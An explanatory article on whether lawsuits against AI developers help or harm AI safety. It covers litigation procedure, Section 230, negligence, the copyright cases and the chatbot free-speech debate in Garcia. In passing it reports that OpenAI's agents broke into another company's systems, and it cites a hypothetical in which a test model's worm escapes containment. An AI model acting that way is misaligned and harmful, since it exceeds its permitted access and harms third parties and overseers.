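# Backfire risks of lawsuits against AI developers

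## How a lawsuit against an AI developer can help safety or harm it

In a civil lawsuit against an AI developer, a person, organisation or government asks a court to make the company pay money or change what it does. Most of these cases are American. People have sued over copied books, chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide and the collection of children's data. In a few cases, they have sued to stop companies from building more powerful models at all. Some AI policy researchers think such suits can make AI safer, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take more care. A suit can also backfire and leave AI less safe than if nobody had brought it.

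Few plaintiffs in late 2026 are suing AI developers for the sake of AI safety itself. Copyright owners, who want payment for works used as training data, account for the most cases and the most money at stake, according to *AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026), a survey from the law firm Jones Walker. Users and bereaved families want compensation for suicides, delusions and violence that they trace to chatbots. State attorneys general want penalties for what they regard as false claims of safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted thirteen new complaints against OpenAI in two days of October, eight of them from states. Elon Musk sued OpenAI while running a competitor, and other plaintiffs accuse the leading developers of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and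 Google made illegal deal*, 2026). Some organisations that support these suits have a larger purpose. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that helped launch cases against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google, describes them in *Policy in Action* as an attempt to set precedents for how the legal system regulates AI.

### The course of a suit

The case that comes closest to being about AI safety itself began on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. A civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff says what the defendant did, names the law that makes it wrong and asks for a remedy. The remedy may be money, a declaration of the parties' rights, or an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. The nonprofits want an injunction against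 further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they argue that the companies' business practices are unfair under California law and amount to a public nuisance.

A complaint is normally public from the day it is filed. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the four groups draw heavily on the companies' own words. They cite the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25 percent risk that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's stock-market filing, which warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

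The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, an early request to end the case. The judge takes the alleged facts as true and asks only whether the law would give a remedy for them. The defendant may also argue that the court has no power over the dispute, or that the plaintiff lacks standing, which means that the plaintiff has suffered no injury of its own. The nonprofits contend that they were injured because the threat from new models forced them to divert resources from other planned work, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A suit first makes law when the judge rules on a motion to dismiss, because the judge has to decide a legal question that other judges will also face, such as whether a chatbot is a product.

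If the claim survives, discovery follows. Each side must hand over relevant documents, and witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath in depositions. This stage matters most to anyone who hopes to learn what an AI company knew about the dangers of its model, but it happens in private. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, journalists have no right to attend depositions, and evidence exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record. Internal documents mostly reach the public later, when a party attaches them to a motion or shows them to a jury, and a judge can still seal them.

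Once the evidence is gathered, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when no significant factual dispute remains. OpenAI won one of the first decided AI defamation cases this way in May 2025, when a Georgia court held that nobody could reasonably have taken a false ChatGPT output as a statement of fact in the circumstances. Such a ruling also makes law, though Ryan and colleagues read this one narrowly because the person who received the output knew it was false and never passed it on.

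If the case reaches trial, the jury decides whether the defendant is more likely than not responsible, a standard that U.S. Courts explains in *Civil Cases*. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but lawyers and insurers pay close attention to the amount awarded. The overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, by a judge's order or a settlement. A settlement sets no precedent, and its terms often stay secret, as may any documents not yet filed in court.

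The side that loses can appeal. Appellate judges hear no witnesses; they check the trial court's legal rulings against the record. Their published opinions are binding precedent for the courts below them, while a trial judge's opinion is only persuasive, so other trial judges can disagree with it. Appealing a weak case therefore increases the risk of backfire. Losing before a trial judge mostly damages only that case, but losing again on appeal may block similar claims by everyone in the state, or in the several states that a federal appeals court covers.

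### Negligence, product liability and Section 230

Claims over injury usually rest on tort law, the largely judge-made rules about who must compensate whom for harm. Under its basic rule, negligence, anyone who fails to take reasonable care and thereby causes a foreseeable injury owes damages. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example in which a company's researchers test a new model by asking it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. A jury would ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions. Evidence that it had broken a safety statute or ignored standard industry precautions would count strongly against it, so the safety practices that AI companies adopt voluntarily can become the measure by which courts judge their rivals.

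The law imposes strict liability for a few activities, such as storing explosives in a town, which means the defendant must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts are reluctant to add to that list. Product liability, which falls between strict liability and negligence, makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective design or a missing warning. States differ in how much weight they give to the manufacturer's care. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought that most courts would not treat software on its own as a product. In August 2026, Ryan and colleagues reported that early rulings had let product liability claims over chatbots proceed past the motion to dismiss.

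The U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". A social network is therefore generally not liable for a user's libel. But the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information as a content provider, and a chatbot's developer looks much more like the author of its answers than a social network looks like the author of a post. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, did not plead Section 230 in a suit over its product. One commentator told Fortune (2025) that the omission was a kind of recognition that the defence probably fails for chatbots.

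In March 2026 a federal trial court in California came close to the question in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent investment advertisements that Meta's AI tools had helped to write. The judge denied Meta protection under Section 230. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, call the reasoning unprecedented because no court in the federal Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had previously let a claim proceed on the theory that a platform itself created such an advertisement. Other courts may follow the ruling but don't have to. In April, Massachusetts's highest court made binding law for its state when it rejected a Section 230 defence to claims about the design of Instagram. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* describes that decision.

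The Ninth Circuit then ruled that Meta could not immediately appeal the denial of its motions to dismiss based on Section 230. Meta had argued that it could appeal at once because the statute gives it immunity, but Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's opinion in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) held that the court lacked jurisdiction. Mike Masnick, in a post among Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*, objects that the ruling turns a protection against being sued into a mere defence against liability, when the whole value of the statute was to end bad cases early. A defendant that loses this argument now generally has to go through discovery before a higher court will hear it.

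### How suits could make AI safer

The main argument that lawsuits help safety is deterrence. A developer that must pay for injuries will spend money to prevent them, as long as prevention costs less than the damages it expects, without waiting for a regulator to tell it how. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges in many states are harder for an industry to capture than a single agency, and that liability can push a company to do more than regulation requires. Discovery can also reveal what a company knows internally, and suits can end in orders or settlements that change a product.

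These effects matter more where there is little regulation. With no general federal law on the safety of frontier AI, states and private groups have turned to the courts. Claims Journal reported that Florida asked a judge in September 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that OpenAI said afterwards it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards. The motion may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company's systems in July, which could also have prompted it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, expects modest gains from the chatbot cases. He told Axios (*Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, 2026) that the cases could lead to mandatory tests for specific harms, which would be narrower than the safety testing some people want, and could break "the taboo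 that AI must always be unregulated."

Even supporters of liability concede that it has many limits. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to choose. A plaintiff has to prove causation, but if a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Cases take years, and sometimes decades, to get from complaint to final judgment, and when they settle, courts lose a chance to clarify the rules. Harms spread thinly over a whole society, such as election interference, seldom give any one person a claim. Another supporter of liability, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that a single company will do too little safety research even if it pays for every injury it causes, because the benefits of that research go to everyone.

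For catastrophic risk, the most important limit on lawsuits is that a developer cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer has assets worth *W* and its model has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, its expected loss is at most *p* × min(*H*, *W*). A company worth $50 billion therefore has the same expected loss from a $50 billion accident as from an equally likely $5 trillion one, and has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about an accident that kills a million people, and proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, as a remedy.

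In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would make AI safer by demanding safeguards before they agree to share the risk. They base this on insurance against cyberattacks. Insurers had little data on attacks, judged their clients by questionnaires and set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. Lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept investigation findings out of the record for fear of later litigation. Schwarcz and Wolff expect greater AI liability to have similar results, with more lawyers and "symbolic safeguards" but little reduction in risk, and they prefer laws that require companies to report incidents.

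Their evidence is an analogy, and others interpret the same history differently. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard. For now, many insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. State commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

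### What counts as backfire

A suit backfires when it leaves safety, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm from AI systems, worse than if nobody had brought it, regardless of what the plaintiff hoped for. None of the limits above is a backfire in this sense. A suit that deters nobody, for example, wastes money but leaves safety unchanged.

A lawsuit therefore does not backfire just because the plaintiffs lose. The plaintiffs in *Bouck* eventually lost, as Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports, but later plaintiffs can still cite what the judge wrote about Section 230. A suit can also have a bad effect without backfiring. For example, it might lead a company to send all its incident reports through lawyers, so that outsiders learn less, but also to repair the flaw that was injuring its users. If the repair prevents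 more harm than the secrecy allows, the suit has helped safety overall. Often nobody can make this comparison with confidence, because nobody observes what the company would have done without the suit.

A lawsuit can harm safety through the precedent it sets, the defendant's conduct, or the reactions of others. The first is the most direct. A plaintiff with weak facts may raise a new legal question and get a ruling that protects developers in later, stronger cases.

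A lawsuit can worsen a developer's conduct long before any ruling. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company may avoid investigating or documenting its models' risks, because such a record could help a plaintiff prove negligence. But lawsuits can also encourage companies to test their models and document the results. In the Georgia defamation case, OpenAI's efforts to reduce false outputs helped defeat the negligence claim, and Ryan and colleagues advise their clients to "build a record" of tests and safeguards. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on what the company expects to find.

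Lawsuits also provoke reactions from other people, especially legislators, and Section 230 began as one such reaction. In 1995 the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont won a ruling from a New York trial court that the online service Prodigy could be liable as a publisher for a user's post because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling bound no other court, but it meant that a service took on more legal risk by moderating. Congress responded the next year with a liability shield for the whole industry, and one of the statute's stated purposes was to remove disincentives for blocking and filtering technology. Van der Merwe and colleagues leave open whether the law was desirable on balance, but they think it may have hindered the proper governance of social media and that a similarly broad shield for frontier AI companies would be a mistake.

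## The authors' copyright suits and the cost of weak test cases

The copyright suits are the most numerous, so they give the best evidence on whether a badly chosen lawsuit makes bad law. Lawyers who want to change the law usually look for a test case with a clearly injured plaintiff and a court likely to be receptive, and they raise easier questions before harder ones. The NAACP's lawyers spent years suing segregated graduate and law schools before they challenged segregation in primary schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*. Nobody planned the copyright suits against AI developers that way. Novelists, programmers, music publishers and a legal database company sued separately, and judges had to rule on whatever arguments and evidence each plaintiff brought.

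### Kadrey v. Meta

In 2023 a group of authors sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books without permission. The thirteen plaintiffs included the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but found that publishers mostly did not hold the rights it needed. It turned to shadow libraries, websites that give away pirated books. After the question of using these libraries reached its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on what it had downloaded, including at least 666 copies of the plaintiffs' books.

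Meta did not dispute that it had copied the books. It relied on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the copied work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. For the first factor, the judge mainly asks whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something different from the original.

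In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal trial court in San Francisco weighed the four fair use factors. He found Meta's purpose highly transformative, because people read novels for pleasure and use Llama to edit emails or write code. The nature of the works favoured the authors, since copyright protects creative writing most strongly, but this factor rarely decides a case. He thought it reasonable for Meta to copy whole books, because they train a model better than partial ones. Courts treat the last factor, harm to the market for the original works, as the most important. Because the first factor favoured Meta so strongly, the authors had to win decisively on market harm.

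The authors offered two theories of market harm, both of which Chhabria called "clear losers". The first was that Llama could reproduce their text. But Meta had trained its models not to repeat memorised passages, and neither side's expert could extract more than about 50 words from any of the books, even with prompts designed to do so. The second, their main focus, was that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for AI training. Chhabria rejected this as circular. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee for that copying, so if the lost fee counted as market harm, the market-harm factor would favour the owner in every case.

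Chhabria thought market dilution was the argument that could have won. A model trained on books can help people produce huge numbers of new ones, which can take sales from the originals without copying a sentence. He expected the effect to vary. Agatha Christie's sales would probably hold up, but large numbers of machine-written mysteries might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed, and news articles and gardening guides seemed more vulnerable than literary novels. Meta replied that competition from non-infringing books does not count. Chhabria answered that a reader who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one has still substituted one for the other, and that no earlier technology could produce millions of substitutes.

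The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. When Meta pointed out that they had no evidence of lost sales, they referred briefly to an expert report that cited articles about AI-written books flooding Amazon. Chhabria noted that they had not shown that Llama itself could write such books, that the books competed with theirs, or how many sales they would lose. They also had not shown that the damage would be worse than if Meta had trained Llama without copyrighted books. Fair use is a defence, so Meta carried the burden of proof, but its expert found no visible effect on the plaintiffs' sales after the release of Llama 3, and the authors needed some evidence to counter that. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) recounts that the judge repeatedly asked about a flooded market at the hearing,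 but discovery on these claims had closed by then.

On 25 June 2025 Chhabria ruled for Meta, but wrote that the ruling established only that these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record" for the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful. Two days later the authors lost another claim, that Meta had unlawfully removed copyright notices from their books. Barry Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025) explains that this claim failed because the copying now counted as fair use.

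### Bartz v. Anthropic

Two days before the Kadrey ruling, Judge William Alsup of the same court decided a very similar case involving Anthropic, which had also taken books from pirate sites. Alsup held that training its Claude models on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. *Copywrong* (2025), a comparison of the two decisions by the law firm MBHB, counts this as a partial win for Anthropic and the Kadrey ruling as a full win for Meta, reached by very different reasoning. Alsup reasoned that training a model harms authors no more than teaching schoolchildren to write well does. Chhabria called the analogy inapt, because one person with a model can produce countless competing works.

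The judges also disagreed about piracy, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria thought a download had to be judged by its ultimate purpose, which was training, and therefore found it fair as well. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs had stressed piracy, so they lost on this point less because of poor preparation than because of which judge heard the case. Choosing plaintiffs more carefully would not have removed that risk.

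Alsup then let the *Bartz* authors pursue the piracy claim as a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Copyright law normally lets a court award at least $750 for each infringed work without proof of lost sales, so a class covering hundreds of thousands of books exposed Anthropic to enormous damages. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. That overstates its significance, because Anthropic had won on training and paid to settle the claim over pirated copies. Alsup's ruling would have posed little risk to a developer that bought its books.

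The settlement ended the case before any appeals court could review either half of the decision. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Kadrey*, the authors got a large payment, but the ruling that training is fair use remained in place.

### Two other weak cases

In *Doe v. GitHub*, anonymous programmers sued the code-hosting site GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over coding assistants trained on public code. Open-source licences usually let anyone reuse code as long as the author's name and copyright notice stay attached. The programmers relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 that forbids removing this information. They could have argued that the companies removed it when copying code into the training data, or that the assistants removed it when producing similar code without the notices.

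In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of the programmers' claim in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026). Judge Eric Miller rejected the argument about outputs on its merits, reasoning that the assistants remove nothing because they write new code that never carried a notice. The panel refused to consider the argument about training because the programmers had forfeited it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that they had not adequately alerted the court that they wanted to pursue it. After four years of litigation, the case had produced no ruling on how the models were built.

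*Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case that OpenAI won, was weak because the only known reader of the false output did not believe it. Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first over a chatbot's defamatory output. ChatGPT's disclaimers had also warned the journalist about errors, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). The judge would have had a much harder question to decide if the first plaintiff had lost a job or a contract over a chatbot's falsehood.

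### Whether weak cases make bad law

People who worry about weak test cases assume that a weak case reaches judgment, the judge states a general rule, later courts follow it, and developers who no longer fear a suit lose a reason for caution. A suit backfires in this way only if all four assumptions hold.

Weak cases reach judgment. Any author with a registered copyright can sue, and supporters who see a case going wrong can do little about it. In *Kadrey*, copyright professors filed a brief for the authors, and Chhabria thought their argument on transformative use was much stronger than the authors'. But a brief from outsiders cannot supply missing evidence about sales. Lawyers who bring several of these suits do not necessarily solve the problem either. Some of the same lawyers, including Joseph Saveri and Matthew Butterick, represented the authors in *Kadrey* and the programmers in *GitHub*.

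Developers also affect which cases reach judgment, because they can settle the ones they expect to lose and fight the rest. Anthropic paid to end a class action over piracy, while Meta pressed for an early ruling against thirteen individuals. If developers do this consistently, published decisions will favour them more than the merits of all the claims would justify. This would happen even if every plaintiff's lawyer were excellent, and it is probably a bigger problem than careless filing.

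The rulings were narrower than the backfire argument requires. Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases, and his decision bound only the thirteen plaintiffs because no class had been certified. Meta accepted that limit by asking for a ruling before class certification. Covington's *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the *Walters* ruling depended on the journalist's position. A plaintiff whose readers were fooled might therefore still win. OpenAI's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini (2025) called the decision "precedent-setting". It came from a trial court, but it rested on several independent grounds, and later defendants can use any of them.

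In *GitHub*, the programmers' most obvious mistake, forfeiting an argument, did the least damage to the law, because the next plaintiff can still raise that argument. The general rule came from the argument they did present properly. That rule has limits, according to CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a comment from a technology trade association that had urged the court to rule this way. Close similarity between two pieces of code can still serve as circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

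Later trial judges need not follow such rulings either, and Chhabria departed from Alsup's reasoning within two days, though both sat in the same district. Plaintiffs also learn from losses. Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025) described the decision as a roadmap for future plaintiffs, but doubted that authors could use it yet. The Authors Guild (2025), a writers' organisation, said that Meta had won only on technical grounds. This understates the loss, since failing to prove harm is a failure on the merits, but the next group of authors does know what to prove.

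The help Chhabria gave them is as fragile as the ruling itself. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) points out that his passages on dilution are dicta, remarks that the decision did not depend on. The theory is also hard to prove, because a plaintiff has to estimate what sales would have been if the same company had trained the same model without copyrighted books.

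### The appeals

*GitHub* is the clearest example of an appeal spreading the damage from a weak case. The programmers appealed the dismissal before the rest of their case was over, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling now binds every federal trial court in a region where many AI companies are based. A day after the opinion came out, Anthropic cited it against music publishers suing over song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The publishers had no part in the programmers' choices but now have to contend with the ruling.

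It is less clear that the rule is bad. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as a win for internet users and programmers (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). If the court read the statute correctly, a stronger plaintiff would also have lost on this point.

The developer lost the other important appeal. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, sued the startup Ross Intelligence for training a legal search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of points of law in judicial opinions. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that the training was not fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the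 first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

Thomson Reuters had the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked. In the Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross had advertised its prices against Westlaw's and that some law firms had switched. The trial judge had compared the texts and found 2,243 headnotes that Ross's contractors had plainly copied. The victory was of little use against Ross, which had shut down years earlier, but it gave other copyright owners a binding precedent in one circuit.

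Commentators disagree about how far that precedent reaches. Ross's tool returned passages from existing judicial opinions rather than generating text, and Montgomery-Reeves called the matter "an ordinary copyright case". In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, a group of rights holders, Madigan expects the decision to matter for chatbots too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for treating the headnotes as protected at all and calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Mills reads the decision as denying fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. If other courts adopt that reading, the lawyers in *Kadrey* will look less careless than Chhabria made them sound, because the licensing theory he dismissed as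 a clear loser will have been reasonable to pursue.

When the Third Circuit ruled, no appeals court had decided whether training a generative model on copyrighted works is fair use. *Bartz* can no longer lead to an appellate ruling on that question. The June 2025 ruling in *Kadrey* left unresolved a claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other downloaders, and plaintiffs must normally wait for a final judgment on all claims before appealing. In the music publishers' case against Anthropic, PayAuthors lists a hearing on 21 October 2026 for both sides' motions for summary judgment, which cover 499 song lyrics. The publishers complain of copying in Claude's answers as well as in its training. Anthropic argues that they lack evidence of market harm, the same gap that caused the authors in *Kadrey* to lose on fair use.

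### What copyright does for safety

The last premise, that developers lose a reason for caution, is the weakest where copyright is concerned. Copyright gives a developer reasons to be careful about where its data comes from and whether its model repeats that data, but no reason to test whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Chhabria's theory could make a model unlawful for flooding the market for romance novels, but it would not cover a far more dangerous model that competes with no author. He also suggested that training for nonprofit purposes such as national security might be fair use despite some market dilution.

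Copyright claims appear to impose only a small cost on AI developers, which weakens the case for using them to slow AI development. Chhabria explained that a developer that loses on fair use will usually have to buy licences, and would stop only if it could not or would not pay. He expected such companies to "move somewhat more slowly or make somewhat less money", and called it ridiculous to suggest that adverse rulings would halt the technology. Meta had forecast revenue of $460 billion to $1.4 trillion from generative AI over ten years. Its $100 million licensing budget is about 0.02 percent of the low end of that forecast, and a settlement the size of Anthropic's would be about 0.3 percent.

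The suits have uncovered some useful information. Discovery in *Kadrey* produced internal messages about the need for books and showed how high in the company the decision to use pirated ones had gone. But a copyright plaintiff has little reason to ask about a model's dangers.

A copyright suit therefore has little effect on safety, whether it wins or loses. *GitHub* comes closest to a legal backfire, and the only loss was one way of claiming credit for code. The same sequence of events would matter much more in a suit over a death or injury, where an appeals court might be asked to rule that a chatbot's words are protected speech, which would block a whole class of safety claims.

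## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the free-speech defence

A chatbot developer that cannot rely on Section 230 can still invoke the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. The amendment also limits private lawsuits, because a court uses government power when it orders someone to pay damages for their words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida was one of the first to consider whether this protection extends to machine-generated text.

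### The suit and how it ended

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. He had been talking on Character.AI to a chatbot styled after Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, brought a wrongful-death suit against Character Technologies, the company behind the app, as well as its two founders and Google, where engineers had first built the underlying model. She alleged that Sewell had become addicted to the app, had fallen in love with the character and had taken its replies as encouragement. She accused Character Technologies of negligence, selling a defective product and failing to warn parents.

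The company's lawyers argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Courts had repeatedly dismissed suits that blamed media companies for a young person's suicide, and the lawyers cited cases over Ozzy Osbourne's music and the game Dungeons & Dragons, Courthouse News reports. The lawyers relied most on users' right to receive what the chatbots write. Garcia wanted a court order changing how the bots talk, and the company objected that such an order would violate that right, according to the American Enterprise Institute. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that a company might prefer this argument to claiming the words as its own because it could then still deny being the publisher if sued for defamation.

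On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The company's lawyers had compared chatbots with video games and other media that the Constitution protects. Conway thought they had not explained how chatbots resembled these media, or why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also found that the company owed a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

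AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling unfortunate, and the free-speech group FIRE filed a brief arguing that it broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. Goldman argued that stringing words together is speech by definition, so Conway could question only whose speech it was. But Conway had left the question of whether the output was protected for a later stage. Goldman expected the defendants to challenge her view at summary judgment, and thought they would have a strong argument on appeal if she remained unpersuaded.

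The company never made that argument to a higher court. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal a denied motion to dismiss, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that the parties had agreed to settle. Duffy reported for CNN that the agreement included Google and the founders, that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The judge dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

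No court therefore decided whether the chatbot's words were speech, whether the missing age checks made the app defective or whether the app caused the boy's death. Other judges can still cite Conway's order, but it does not bind them. The case helped plaintiffs rather than backfiring on them. Goldman called the order "extremely dangerous" for the AI industry and predicted that lawyers would take it as encouragement to file more suits, and the defendants, who might have had the order overturned, paid to end the case instead.

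### Is a chatbot's output speech?

People in this debate disagree about the rights of the developers who build a chatbot and the users who read its answers, but hardly any of them think the chatbot has rights of its own.

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson lean towards protecting AI output as speech. They compare a developer, who chooses the training data and uses human feedback to encourage some answers and discourage others, to a publisher who founds a newspaper and hires reporters. They admit that the comparison is shaky, because nobody at the company has written or even seen most of what the model produces.

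Volokh and his co-authors think readers' rights make a stronger case. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans confirm to the post office that they wanted to receive foreign communist propaganda. The people who wanted to read the propaganda had First Amendment rights even though the foreign government that sent it had none. Volokh and his co-authors argue that readers have the same interest in a chatbot's answers, regardless of who or what wrote them. People also use chatbots to draft their own writing, and courts already protect the use of a camera to gather material for one's own speech.

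Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, worries most about government censorship. Sixty percent of Americans use AI to find information, and he argues that if its output were unprotected, officials could order a model not to discuss immigration enforcement or the horrors of slavery. Barthold wrote this at the think tank TechFreedom and has since joined NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, but the danger he describes doesn't depend on his employer. He also thinks that calling a model a product doesn't affect its First Amendment protection, because books are products too.

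Salib (2024), a law professor who advises the Center for AI Safety, makes the fullest case against protection. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, he argues that when a chatbot answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating anything. He contrasts chatbots with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player works as a border agent in a totalitarian state. Its designer had a view of such states and built the game to express it. A chatbot's developer wants a system that can say almost anything, including things the developer would reject. The user didn't write the answer either, and asked in order to hear something new. Salib argues that the developer's being a corporation doesn't change this, because a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it.

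Salib agrees that readers have an interest in the output, but thinks it deserves weaker protection, of the kind courts give to listening and to tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers. Volokh and his co-authors think that *Lamont* gives readers of AI output nearly all the rights that a human author's readers would have. The two sides disagree mainly about how strong the protection should be.

Salib's argument rests partly on his claim that developers could neither predict nor control what their models say, and that part may weaken as the technology improves. Volokh and colleagues already pointed to Anthropic's practice of training a model on a written "constitution" of principles. As a company gets better at giving its model a settled character and opinions, it can more easily claim that the model's answers express the company's own views.

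The Supreme Court has only hinted at whether the First Amendment protects AI output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves its decisions to an AI tool. Three other justices raised a similar doubt. Conway relied on Barrett's opinion, but it was a concurrence and therefore not binding.

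The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) takes a position between the two camps. Its senior counsel, Megan Iorio, told a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that there is "no extreme answer". Some of what developers do when they build a chatbot is expressive and a lot of it is not, but it is hard to tell which is which. Conway tries to do so by distinguishing a defective app from the ideas in it.

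Goldman thinks the distinction fails because a chatbot produces words, so nobody can describe what is wrong with it without describing those words. That is a good objection to a claim that the bot was too romantic, but a much weaker one to a claim that the app had no age check or no way to report a problem, since a judge can assess those features without reading any conversations. Goldman answers that the government may not require age checks at all. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify their visitors' ages. Sunstein's *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024) sorts the cases in a more familiar way, by whether a restriction targets a viewpoint, a subject or neither. Restrictions that target neither are the easiest to justify under free-speech law.

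### What each view means for negligence claims

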